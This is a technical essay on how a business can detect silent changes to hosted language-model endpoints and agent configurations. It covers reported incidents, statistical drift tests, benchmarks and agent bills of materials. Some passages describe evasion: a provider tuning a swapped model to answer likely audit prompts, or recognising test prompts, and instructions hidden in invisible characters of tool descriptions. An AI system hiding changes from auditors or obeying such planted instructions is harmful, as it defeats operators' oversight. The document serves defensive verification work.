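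On 14 May 2025, somebody changed Grok's prompt to make it give a specific response on a political topic, and Grok kept bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) reports that xAI publicly said the change had circumvented its review process for prompt changes.

The July case was a faulty update, not an unauthorised one. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that new code brought back outdated instructions. The update was live for 16 hours, during which Grok praised Hitler. xAI said the cause was "independent of the underlying language model", according to KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025). Comparing digests of the weights would therefore not have revealed it.

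IT-Online reports that after the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub so the public could review every change. The July fault followed less than two months later. Outsiders can review a published prompt, but they can't confirm that the running bot uses it or that no other code adds instructions. xAI's statements are about the bot on X, so they don't show that its API customers received the altered instructions.

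### A cheaper model under the same name

A provider could also save money by quietly serving a smaller or quantized model. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) name this risk in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, but the incidents they cite, those at xAI and Anthropic, were altered prompts and faults. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Providers are unlikely to disclose a secret substitution, so the fact that they haven't reported one is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

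The suspicion is more reasonable when another company hosts an open-weight model. That company can cut its costs by serving a quantized version, or a smaller model trained to imitate the original, while customers see only the original name.

Ristea and Mavroudis describe how a provider could also update a model and tune the new version to give the old answers to the questions an auditor is likely to ask. The provider might not regard this as substitution, since it would see itself as still serving the same model.

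### When a claim loses its subject

Ristea and Mavroudis argue that any safety claim about a hosted model has two parts. The first is that somebody tested a certain configuration and found that it had some property. The second, which can be false even when the first is true, is that people who use the model's name later will reach that configuration.

They write *r*(*i*; *c*) for the configuration that a name *i* leads to in circumstances *c*, such as a certain time, user and region. The configuration includes everything that could materially affect the tested behaviour, including prompts, classifiers and hardware. The name is stable over a set of circumstances *C* if there is one configuration *s* such that

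*r*(*i*; *c*) = *s* for every *c* in *C*.

A claim is *bound* if the name is stable in every circumstance where people will rely on the claim, and *unbound* otherwise. Suppose the shop tests its model on Monday and finds that the model always asks a supervisor before a large refund. To rely on this until Friday, the shop needs the name to refer to the same configuration all week, on every server that might answer. If the name is unstable, the claim may still hold on Friday, but the shop can't tell from the name.

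Regulators can have the same difficulty. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and authorities in Europe and the United States took action. According to Ristea and Mavroudis, it remains unclear which version produced the images and which one xAI deployed to fix the problem.

Ristea and Mavroudis also tested the most detailed identifier they could find, a field called `system_fingerprint` that OpenAI returns with some replies. OpenAI says the field identifies the configuration of its servers and advises developers to treat a new value as a sign of change. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 values for six model names. They sent the same prompt each time from one account, with temperature 0 (which makes the model pick the most probable token) and a fixed random seed.

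| Model name | Distinct values in 11,600 replies | Share of the most common value |
|---|---|---|
| `gpt-4o-2024-05-13` | 37 | 18.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-11-20` | 77 | 14.8% |
| `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` | 129 | 10.2% |
| `gpt-4o` | 137 | 10.4% |
| `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` | 163 | 8.4% |
| `gpt-4.1` | 223 | 7.2% |

They sent the requests for each name in 116 batches of 100. Four names had more than 116 distinct values, so some batches must have contained more than one. At least part of the variation therefore comes from differently configured servers running at the same time, not from successive updates.

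The values did show which snapshots the aliases pointed to. `gpt-4o` shared 121 values with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the newer November one, which fits OpenAI's documentation that the alias pointed to the August snapshot.

Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that none of the six names, including the dated ones, is stable enough to serve as a reference. The data support a narrower conclusion, that an operator can't use the fingerprint field as a digest. OpenAI doesn't document exactly what the field depends on, and a new value might mean new weights or just a different server. By their own definition, a name is unstable only if the configurations differ materially, but they compared only the fingerprints, not the replies. OpenAI has also deprecated the field and left it out of its newer Responses API.

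### Why a lockfile cannot hold a hosted model

A lockfile works for packages because the shop downloads the files, and the installer can check their digests. A hosted model stays with the provider, so the shop has no files to check. The shop can write a snapshot name in its lockfile, but that name is only a request, which the provider may not fulfil. The model name returned with the reply is also only the provider's claim about which model ran.

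A package can declare which versions of other packages it needs, but Cesarano and Monperrus point out that AI components depend on each other in ways that nobody declares. For example, the refund agent's code might require the word "APPROVE" on the first line of each reply. If an update makes the model begin with a polite sentence, the refunds stop, and no installer could have detected the incompatibility beforehand.

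Pinning a snapshot is still worthwhile because it protects against planned replacements. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a benchmark on which GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers fell from 84% to 51% in three months, and say there was no earlier version to go back to. That claim seems too strong for API customers, since OpenAI's list of retired models includes `gpt-4-0314`, a March 2023 snapshot that remained available until March 2026.

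The shop should also send settings such as reasoning effort explicitly, because a provider can change the defaults. It should keep its prompts in its own code. OpenAI is moving customers toward this and plans to shut down its service for storing reusable prompts on 30 November 2026.

### Self-hosted weights and contracts

If the shop runs an open-weight model on its own servers, it can check the digest of the weights, fix the precision, pin the inference software like any other image, and keep using the model for as long as it likes. An upgrade to the inference software or a GPU driver could still cause a fault like Anthropic's compiler bug, but the shop would have a record of the upgrade and could reverse it. But the shop has to pay for the hardware, apply security fixes itself and do without models whose developers keep the weights private. Renting an open-weight model from a hosting company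 brings few of these benefits, because that company controls the weights and the servers.

For a closed model, the shop can try to get a better promise by contract. OpenAI says some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity, which would let them keep using a model after its shutdown date. A contract could also name the snapshot, its precision and the provider's own prompts and classifiers, and require notice before any of them change. A small shop probably lacks the bargaining power for this. A larger customer could claim damages if the provider broke the contract, but to discover the breach it would still need to get evidence from the provider's hardware or test the replies itself.

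## Testing whether an endpoint still serves the same model

The shop can't hash its hosted model, but it can resend the prompts it used at approval and compare the new replies with the old ones. This tests the model endpoint, which is the network address and model name the agent uses to call the model. The comparison has to allow for replies that differ even when nothing has changed.

### Comparing two samples of replies

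Let *P* be the distribution of replies at approval, meaning the probability of every possible reply to each test prompt, and let *Q* be the distribution today. The shop can't see either distribution, but every reply it stores is a sample from one of them. A two-sample test assumes that *P* = *Q* and calculates a p-value, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if that assumption is true. The shop raises an alarm if the p-value is below a level α chosen beforehand, often 0.05. If nothing has changed, it gets a false alarm with probability α. The test's *power* is the probability that it detects a particular real change.

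The reference replies can come from a source other than the endpoint being tested. For an open-weight model, the shop could run the published weights itself, and for a model bought through a reseller, it could query the developer's own endpoint. Either reference can show whether the endpoint serves the advertised model. Replies stored at approval can only show whether the endpoint has changed since then, and the shop can't collect them later.

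### Why identical requests get different replies

Most variation is deliberate, because the inference software picks each token at random. The probabilities come from a score *z*, called a logit, that the model computes for every token in its vocabulary. At temperature *T*, the probability of token *i* is

p(*i*) = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*).

A low temperature concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring token, but replies can vary even at temperature 0 because the scores fluctuate. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch can slightly change the arithmetic. Successive requests may also go to different GPUs. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny fluctuation can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the reply continues from a different token.

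Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to GPT-4.1 repeatedly for two weeks and found that the probabilities of the first token in the reply fluctuated around steady averages. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, ran their own copies of two open-weight models and compared the outputs with those from several hosting services. Although the models always chose the most probable token, the outputs never matched exactly across 100 prompts. The exact comparison that worked for many tools would therefore raise constant false alarms for model endpoints.

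### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, framed the problem as a two-sample test, and later researchers use their method as a baseline. It counts the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token, then combines three averages of this count:

MMD = (average within the old replies) + (average within the new replies) − 2 × (average between old and new).

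MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy. Suppose two old replies agree at 12 positions on average, two new ones also agree at 12, but an old and a new reply agree at only 9. The result, in unscaled counts, is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If nothing had changed, all three averages would be about equal and the result would be close to zero. To get a p-value, Gao and colleagues repeat the calculation many times on pairs of samples that both come from the reference.

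The evaluation used 25 prompts that asked models to continue a Wikipedia passage. With ten replies per prompt, each up to 50 tokens long, the method had a median power of 77.4% to detect alterations such as quantized weights and watermarks (hidden statistical patterns in the text). It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It detected every swap between different models, except within the Llama family, where its power was about 75%.

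In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints at nine companies that offered Meta's Llama models. Eleven gave replies that differed from those of Meta's published weights, whether the weights were run at 32-bit or 16-bit precision. Perplexity's version of one model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Percy Liang, a coauthor of the paper, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. According to the paper, no provider saw the results before publication.

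Each audit cost less than a dollar, which is cheap for an occasional check. An hourly check needs something cheaper.

### Log-probability tracking

A reply contains only the tokens that the software picked, but some APIs also return the logarithms of the probabilities of the most likely tokens, usually between five and twenty. These *logprobs* contain much more information per request. Chauvin and colleagues use them as follows:

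1. Send a very short prompt, such as "x", and request one token of output with its logprobs.
2. Repeat this until there are *N* responses from each of the two periods.
3. List every token that appears in any response. If a response doesn't include one of them, use the lowest logprob in that response, since the missing token can't have had a higher one.
4. Average each token's logprob over each period, and compute the average absolute difference.

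With *n* tokens on the list, the result is

*S* = (1/*n*) Σᵢ |*a*ᵢ − *b*ᵢ|,

where *a*ᵢ is token *i*'s average logprob in the first period and *b*ᵢ its average in the second. Suppose the shop tracks two tokens and has three responses from each period.

| | Logprobs at approval | Average | Logprobs today | Average | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token A | −0.48, −0.50, −0.52 | −0.50 | −0.58, −0.60, −0.62 | −0.60 | 0.10 |
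| Token B | −1.18, −1.20, −1.22 | −1.20 | −0.98, −1.00, −1.02 | −1.00 | 0.20 |

Here *S* = (0.10 + 0.20)/2 = 0.15. To check whether chance could explain this, the shop pools the six responses and splits them into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways. If nothing has changed, each of these splits was equally likely to be the split by date. The p-value is the share of splits for which *S* is at least 0.15. Only the actual split by date and the same split with its groups swapped reach 0.15, so the p-value is 2/20 = 0.10.

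The p-value is above 0.05 even though the two periods in the table don't overlap, because three responses per period can never produce a lower p-value. With ten per period there are 184,756 splits, and the lowest possible p-value is about 0.00001. Checking every split would take a while, so the shop would use a random selection of them.

### Accuracy and cost

To measure accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models by fine-tuning them (training them a little further), removing some of their weights, or adding random noise. They report the AUC, the probability that a test of an altered model gives a higher score than a test of an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

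| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from the MMLU benchmark | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be more accurate than the algebra questions, but it is over two thousand times cheaper. The costs are based on GPT-4.1's prices and cover one response to each prompt per hour. At that rate, the shop needs ten hours to collect the ten new responses that these tests used. A changed model could handle refunds during that time.

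The method could often detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. It was less reliable at detecting LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that changes the weights much less. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters, and the same researchers designed both the method and the benchmark, so its accuracy on large commercial models is uncertain.

Many endpoints don't return logprobs. On OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 model providers, 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. A March 2025 survey by Cai and colleagues lists Anthropic among the providers that did not. Providers can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API.

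### Suspected changes at 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 189 real endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at seven providers, 34 of them affecting open-weight models. Over a combined 42.8 years of observation, that is a rate of 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year.

They found these changes using *S* itself, not the p-value. Each hour, they computed *S* between the latest 24 responses and the 24 before them, and recorded a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. The shift in the worked example, 0.15, would not have counted.

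None of the 37 suspected changes has been independently confirmed. The researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Some of the 37 may be trivial. At one endpoint, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, which probably means only the tokenizer (the software that converts between text and tokens) had changed.

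They found no changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints, including `gpt-4o-2024-08-06`, for which Ristea and Mavroudis later got many different `system_fingerprint` values. The two studies cover different periods, but together they suggest that many of those values came from servers that behave almost identically.

### The chance of a change within 90 days

Suppose the shop wants to know how long an approval is likely to last. If changes happen at a constant rate of 0.86 per year, independently of each other, the chance of at least one in 90 days is

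1 − exp(−0.86 × 90/365) ≈ 0.19.

The formula roughly fits the study's own data. Endpoints were observed for about 83 days on average, and 29 of the 189, or 15%, had at least one suspected change. The formula predicts 18% for that period, which is slightly too high partly because some endpoints changed more than once.

The average hides large differences between providers, however. The last column applies the same formula to each provider's own rate.

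| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoint-years observed | Chance of a change in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | 9 | 4.1 | 42% |
| Lambda | 6 | 3.2 | 37% |
| Nebius | 7 | 8.2 | 19% |
| Chutes | 11 | 13.0 | 19% |
| xAI | 1 | 2.8 | 8% |
| OpenAI | 0 | 6.9 | 0% |
| All ten providers | 37 | 42.8 | 19% |

Chutes and Nebius account for more than half of the endpoints, so they dominate the average. Most of the other rows are based on only a few events. OpenAI had no changes in 6.9 years, but its true rate could still be as high as 0.43 per year, which would mean a 10% chance of a change in 90 days. The shop shouldn't use the 19% figure for its own model unless it knows nothing about the provider. The study did not include Anthropic.

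### Border inputs

A later paper by Chauvin and colleagues describes *Black-Box Border Input Tracking* (B3IT), a method for endpoints that return only text. A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, as the most likely first token of the reply.

Suppose the tokens "Yes" and "No" have exactly the same score, and an update raises the score of "Yes" by 0.01.

| Temperature | Probability of "Yes" before the update | After the update |
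|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50.2% |
| 0.01 | 50% | 73% |
| 0.001 | 50% | over 99.99% |

The shop would need hundreds of thousands of replies to detect the difference reliably at temperature 1, but only a handful at 0.001. An ordinary prompt won't reveal the difference at the lower temperature, however. If "Yes" starts out one point ahead of "No", the model will answer "Yes" every time, before and after the update.

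The paper proves this in general with a signal-to-noise ratio that measures how easily the best possible test can detect a small change. For two tokens, the squared ratio is proportional to

*p*(1 − *p*) *d*² / *T*²,

where *p* is the probability of the first token and *d* is how far the update moves the two scores relative to each other. If the tokens are tied, *p*(1 − *p*) stays at 1/4, so the ratio grows without limit as *T* approaches zero. If one token is ahead by a gap *g*, *p*(1 − *p*) shrinks roughly like exp(−*g*/*T*). This outweighs the growth of 1/*T*², and the ratio falls to zero.

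Exact ties, which should almost never happen in theory, are common in practice because computers round the scores and the scores fluctuate between requests.

B3IT has two stages. In the first, the shop sends many short random prompts three times each, at the lowest temperature the API allows, and keeps those that get more than one answer, which are called border inputs. It then sends each border input 50 times and stores the answers as a reference. In the second stage, which the shop can repeat as often as it likes, it sends five border inputs three times each and compares the answers with the reference.

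The comparison uses the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token. If the reference for a prompt is 50% "Yes" and 50% "No", two new "Yes" answers and one "No" give a distance of about 0.17, and three identical answers give 0.5. An unchanged model will give three identical answers to a tied prompt a quarter of the time, so one prompt isn't enough. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is (1/4)⁵, or about 0.1%. If an update has broken all five ties, the average distance will be 0.5 at every check.

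### How well B3IT works

B3IT detected altered versions of nine small models with an AUC of 0.9, at a cost of $2.20 per year for hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The best version of Model Equality Testing reached 0.61 at a similar cost and 0.88 at $67 per year. B3IT costs more than log-probability tracking, which costs $0.14, but it completes a full check every hour because it makes 15 requests per hour instead of one.

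Chauvin and colleagues searched for border inputs on 131 commercial endpoints, covering 78 models at 34 providers. They found at least one on 73% of the endpoints with 1,000 prompts per endpoint, and on 76% with 2,000. The figure rose to 78% when they included models that only answered after some paid reasoning. They chose cheap endpoints, so an operator who uses an expensive model can't assume the same success rate. They couldn't use the method on two endpoints because the API hid the start of the output.

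They monitored 53 endpoints from an earlier selection once a day for 23 days. An endpoint counted as changed if the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above 0.5 for at least four days. Eight endpoints met this condition. For one of them, Together AI's public changelog confirms that on 29 January 2026 the company redirected `Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3` to a different model with twice as many parameters, so an agent that used the old name would have kept working.

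Eight changes on 53 endpoints in 23 days correspond to about 2.4 per endpoint per year, nearly three times the rate in the logprob study. The two studies used different endpoints and different rules for what counts as a change, so the higher rate doesn't show that changes became more frequent.

A border input usually stops being one when the model changes, so the shop will probably have to search for new ones after each confirmed change. In this study, the search cost about half a cent per endpoint.

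### Adding up evidence over time

The shop can accumulate evidence from many checks instead of judging each one by itself. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes Stability Monitor, a system that does this. Every few hours it sends 800 short requests from a fixed set of prompts and converts each reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar texts. The 800 embeddings form a *fingerprint* of the endpoint. Stability Monitor compares each new fingerprint with a baseline, using a distance built much like the MMD, and shuffles the replies to get a p-value.

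It then converts the p-values into e-values. An e-value is a number that averages at most 1 when nothing has changed. A common conversion is *e* = 1/(2√*p*), which turns a p-value of 0.04 into 2.5 and a p-value of 0.5 into 0.71. If each p-value remains valid whatever the earlier ones were, the shop can multiply the e-values. If nothing has changed, the probability that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, no matter how many checks the shop makes. With 20 as the alarm threshold, three checks in a row with a p-value of 0.04 don't raise an alarm, because 2.5³ is about 16, but a fourth brings the product to about 39 and does. Leshin and colleagues don't specify their formula or threshold, so these numbers are only an illustration.

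The multiplication could be risky because every new fingerprint is compared with the same baseline. If that baseline happened to be unusual, all later p-values would tend to be too low. A larger baseline would reduce this problem.

The researchers tested Stability Monitor by altering a model they hosted themselves. It detected a switch to a different model family, a newer version, different inference software or quantized weights at the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints, or 14,400 requests, to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. The researchers give one example of each change and no long-run rate of false alarms, so the results show that the approach can work but not how often it fails.

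After an alarm, Stability Monitor makes the latest fingerprint the new baseline. This suits a public service that records when endpoints change. But the shop wants to know whether the model is still the one it approved, so it should also keep the fingerprint taken at approval. Otherwise, its dashboard would soon show a stable endpoint again, although nobody had approved the new model.

The field study of logprobs has a similar limitation, because it compared each day with the day before. If a provider moved customers to a new model over several weeks, the daily changes might all be too small to notice. A comparison with the day of approval would eventually reveal the switch, but it would also pick up every small infrastructure change since then.

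### False alarms from repeated tests

A test with α = 0.05 gives a false alarm in one check out of twenty when nothing has changed. Hourly checks would therefore produce 438 false alarms a year. At 0.86 real changes per year, the shop would investigate about 500 false alarms for every real change, and would presumably stop investigating before it found one.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of tests. For a total false-alarm probability of 5% over 8,760 hourly checks, a check would raise an alarm only if its p-value were below 0.0000057. With ten responses per period, the lowest possible p-value in log-probability tracking is 0.000011, so even a complete replacement of the model could not raise an alarm. At least eleven responses per period would be needed.

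| Method | Requests | Protection against repeated false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 250 replies per audit | A stricter α for each of several prompt sets |
| Log-probability tracking, field study | 1 per hour, compared in blocks of 24 | A large *S*, far above its usual value |
| B3IT, field study | 15 per day | At least four days on each side of the change |
| Stability Monitor | 800 per fingerprint | E-values |

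The rules from the two field studies are practical, but neither has a guaranteed false-alarm rate. B3IT's rule also delays the alarm by at least four days, which is a long time for an agent that pays out money. The shop could issue a warning on the first day and wait until the fourth before concluding that the model has changed.

### Alarms without a cause

An alarm shows that the replies have changed, but not why. In December 2025, Stability Monitor reported a change at Parasail, a company that hosts open-weight models. Parasail confirmed that it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The detection was correct, but the weights may have been unchanged.

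Some endpoints change so often that an alarm means little. In November 2025, nearly every fingerprint of DeepInfra's Kimi K2 endpoint showed a change, while the endpoint run by Moonshot, the model's developer, stayed stable all month. An operator who needs a stable reference would do better to choose a stable provider than to adjust the test to prevent alarms.

Hidden instructions can make an unchanged model fail a test for substitution. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, developed such a test for relays, companies that resell access to other companies' models. The test prompts a model to pick something at random, such as a number or a colour, because each model tends to pick some answers more often than others. With five such prompts and 250 requests, an audit cost between $0.003 and $0.048 on four models, and the test detected most substitutions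 among 16 models. But for some models, even a small change to the system prompt or the settings made the test reject an unchanged model.

For the refund agent, a hidden system prompt is also drift, so the alarm would be justified, but the shop shouldn't accuse the provider of swapping the model. It can narrow down the cause by testing its gateway and the provider's own address at the same time. If only the replies through the gateway have changed, the fault is probably in the gateway.

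### Requests that the tests never make

All of these tests use only a few prompts. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026), which applied Model Equality Testing to unofficial resellers, warns that passing the test doesn't certify that an API serves the right model, since the result applies only to the samples evaluated.

Chauvin and colleagues argue that a single prompt is often enough, because fine-tuning and quantization usually alter all the weights and so affect replies on every subject. The argument is good when the weights change, and their experiments support it, but it is weaker when something else changes. They acknowledge that a provider could shorten replies at busy times without affecting the first token. Similarly, a safety classifier that starts blocking complaints about medicines would not change the reply to the prompt "x".

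Short test prompts can also miss a change, because some providers choose servers by request length and may send a one-letter prompt to different machines from the refund agent's long conversations. The shop should therefore include some realistic refund cases among its test prompts. Model Equality Testing works with any prompts, so the shop could run it on these cases, perhaps once a week, alongside a cheaper hourly test.

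Rare faults are hard to detect by averaging test results. Anthropic's 2025 routing fault at first affected so few requests that a day of hourly tests could easily have missed it. Even if one of those 24 tests had returned an odd response, it would barely have changed the average.

*Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports two numbers for each endpoint. One is the average deviation from a trusted reference. The other describes the worst of several long test runs, because an endpoint that is usually faithful may sometimes send a request to a badly altered server. An agent that makes many calls per task is more likely to reach such a server. Across seven endpoints, neither number was closely related to scores on a test of single science questions. On a benchmark of long computer tasks, endpoints with severe worst runs did relatively worse as the tasks required more use of the model.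 Greater exposure to altered servers is a plausible explanation, but seven endpoints are too few to establish it.

Wu and colleagues also say that a failed test shows an inconsistency only for the prompts, settings and time window tested, and that it doesn't show the model performs worse.

### Substitution by a provider who wants to avoid detection

Cai and colleagues tested how well a customer can detect a provider who deliberately serves a cheaper model. In earlier research, programs trained to recognise a model by its writing style had told different models apart with about 98% accuracy. When Cai and colleagues used such programs to tell four models from their own quantized versions, accuracy was about 50%, the same as guessing.

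Benchmarks were little better at detecting a changed model. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, and its quantized version scored 77.8%. Asking the model for its name didn't help, since models don't reliably report their own size or precision, and a system prompt can tell them to give another name.

Model Equality Testing did worse than in Gao and colleagues' experiments, although the prompts and reply lengths were similar. Its power against quantized versions of smaller models stayed below 20%. Its power was higher for larger models, but when the provider sent only a fifth of the requests to the quantized version, it fell to about 5%, which is no better than the false-alarm rate at α = 0.05.

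Cai and colleagues concluded in April 2025 that tests of output alone are unreliable against subtle substitution, and that no software method available to customers works reliably against a determined provider. Log-probability tracking and B3IT, which came later, are far more sensitive to small changes, so the first conclusion now looks too pessimistic for a provider who isn't trying to hide anything. The second still holds, because even a very sensitive test fails if the provider recognises its prompts. Some are easy to recognise, such as the letter "x" sent every hour, and the provider can answer them with the original model while using the cheaper one for everyone else.

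The shop can make it harder for the provider to recognize test requests. Ristea and Mavroudis recommend two sets of prompts, a public one that anyone can use to repeat the check and a private one that changes over time. If only the replies to the private prompts show a change, the provider may have adapted to the public set. They also suggest making test requests look like ordinary traffic by varying the accounts, addresses and times. This is easier for the refund agent, because the shop can invent complaints that look like real ones and send them through the same account as its customers' messages. But the provider sees every request before it decides which model will answer, so a test based on replies can't rule out substitution.

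## Recording the approved composition and computing what changed

The checks on the image, packages, tools and model all need a reference from the day of approval. If the shop keeps these references in separate places, such as a deployment file, a lockfile and a folder of test replies, it can check each part but can't easily tell which combination it approved. It needs a single record of the composition and a way to compare it with the running agent.

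### What an agent's bill of materials has to list

An ordinary software bill of materials would list the refund agent's packages but not its prompt or tool descriptions, and changing either can change which refunds the agent pays. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, April 2026) proposed an Agent Bill of Materials that includes them. It requires the model's name and version, the digest and origin of the system prompt, and the name and version of every tool. Hashes of the model's weights and the agent's initial memory are optional, as is the date of each tool's last security review.

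Chu describes this as a conceptual specification, not a standard, and claims that attacks like `postmark-mcp` are structurally undetectable without it. That claim is too strong, because the malicious release of that mail tool had a new version number, which an ordinary package list would have shown.

*AgentRiskBOM* (Dutta and Moharir, June 2026) describes a more detailed format that also records what an agent is allowed to do. The format has fields for tool permissions, credentials, memory, logging and the actions that need a person's approval. These matter for the refund agent because somebody could raise the limit above which a payment needs approval without changing any package, prompt or model.

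In a comparison of four kinds of bill of materials on 16 capabilities, AgentRiskBOM covered 14, an SBOM 1, an AI-BOM 1.5 and a machine-learning BOM 2. The comparison favors AgentRiskBOM because 13 of the 16 capabilities concern agents, which the older formats were not designed for. It also understates how far the older formats can be extended. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) describes a bill of materials for skills that records content hashes, permissions and resolved dependencies in a document compatible with CycloneDX, one of the two main SBOM formats.

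A list of an agent's parts can omit how they are connected. According to *AgentFlow* (2026), an agent's bill of materials should also record which agents can call which tools, which resources those tools can reach, and which guards protect high-impact actions. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) proposes adding each tool's high-risk parameters and approval hooks.

The established formats only partly support this. CycloneDX 1.7, which became Ecma International's *Standard ECMA-424* (2025), covers services and machine learning models as well as software. According to Chu, it has equivalents for the names and versions of models and tools, but not for a prompt's digest or a tool's permissions. SPDX, the other main format, has had an AI profile since version 3.0. The profile's contents include model architecture, training data and performance metrics, which describe a model better than they describe an agent.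 Bennet (2026) reports in *What's new in SPDX 3.1* that the next version adds profiles for services and operations and updates the AI profile. When SPDX (2026) released the first candidate for that version in January, it warned that features could still change.

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is working on an agent bill of materials called AgBOM. *AgBOM with CycloneDX* shows an example agent but is marked as a work in progress, and the SPDX version is also unfinished. For now, the shop can list its packages in an existing format and record the other components in a separate file that refers to the package list by digest.

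### Digests, claims and behavioural references

The entries in such a record differ in how much they prove. Here is a possible record for the refund agent.

| Field | What the shop records | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Digest of the image index | Digest |
| Packages | Digest of the lockfile | Digest |
| Tool definitions | Digest of each definition | Digest |
| Prompt template | Digest of the text | Digest |
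| Settings | Digest of the refund limit, temperature and so on | Digest |
| Payment server's code | Version the payment company reports | Provider's claim |
| Model | Snapshot name and provider | Provider's claim |
| Order tool's behaviour | Test inputs and the responses at approval | Behavioural reference |
| Model's behaviour | Test prompts and the replies at approval | Behavioural reference |

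A matching digest means the bytes are the same, whereas a matching provider claim means the provider is still making the same claim. A behavioural reference can reveal a change the provider hasn't announced, but only with some probability and for the inputs the shop tests.

These kinds of evidence are easy to confuse because the shop will also want a digest of the file that contains the model's old replies. That digest shows that nobody has edited that file, but not that the model is the same. Similarly, a hash of the text `support-model-latest` stays the same when the provider points the alias at another model.

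For closed models, Chu proposes that the provider issue a certificate that binds the model's name to a specific version of its API endpoint, much as a web certificate binds a domain name to a key. The shop would then have a signed statement to point to in a dispute. Chu accepts that this would still be a claim, since its value depends on whether the provider is trustworthy.

### From fields to one digest

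The shop can build the record in four steps:

1. Write each field in a fixed format, called its canonical form.
2. Hash each field separately.
3. Make a list with one line per field, containing its name and hash, and sort the lines by name.
4. Hash the list. The result is a single digest for all the recorded fields.

To look for drift, the shop repeats these steps with the current values. If the final digest matches, none of the recorded fields has changed. If not, the shop compares the lists line by line. The shortened hashes below are invented.

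| Field | At approval | Now |
|---|---|---|
| Image | `4e1a…` | `4e1a…` |
| Packages | `90bc…` | `90bc…` |
| Payment tool definition | `7d02…` | `c5f8…` |
| Prompt template | `2ba6…` | `2ba6…` |
| Settings | `e813…` | `e813…` |
| **Combined** | `b731…` | `1f6e…` |

Only the payment tool's definition has changed. The hashes don't show what changed, and nobody can recover the old text from its hash, so the shop must also keep the approved text. Comparing it with the current text might show that the sentence about getting a supervisor's approval is gone.

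### Formatting that causes false alarms

Two programs can write the same settings as different bytes, which produce different hashes. Suppose the record was made from `{"limit":200,"currency":"EUR"}` and a new version of the configuration tool writes `{"currency":"EUR","limit":200}`. The agent behaves identically, but the combined digest changes. If this happens at every release, people will learn to ignore digest changes.

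| Difference | Does the meaning change? | What the canonical form should do |
|---|---|---|
| Fields in another order | No | Sort the field names |
| Extra spaces or line breaks between fields | No | Remove them |
| `200` and `200.0` | Usually not | Use one number format |
| Tools listed in another order | Usually not | Sort the tools by name |
| Fallback models listed in another order | Yes | Keep the order |
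| An invisible character inside a tool description | Possibly | Leave the text as it is |

RFC 8785, a published specification for canonical JSON, covers the first three rows. The shop has to decide for itself whether to sort lists. If it sorted the gateway's list of fallback models, it would miss a change in which model the gateway tries first.

Removing too much from descriptions before hashing them can also hide an attack. A developer might strip invisible characters to avoid alarms about stray formatting, but attackers can hide instructions in those characters. The model would then read the instructions, but the hash would not change.

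### Fields that nobody recorded

If the record omits a field, a change to that field won't raise an alarm. For example, if the refund limit is an environment variable and the record doesn't include it, somebody can raise the limit from €200 to €2,000 and the combined digest will still match.

The shop could reduce this risk by hashing the whole configuration except for a short list of fields, such as timestamps and request counters. A new setting would then raise an alarm until somebody decided whether it mattered, whereas a list of fields to include would miss the setting until somebody added it. The shop can also test the record by changing each setting in a spare copy of the agent and confirming that the digest changes.

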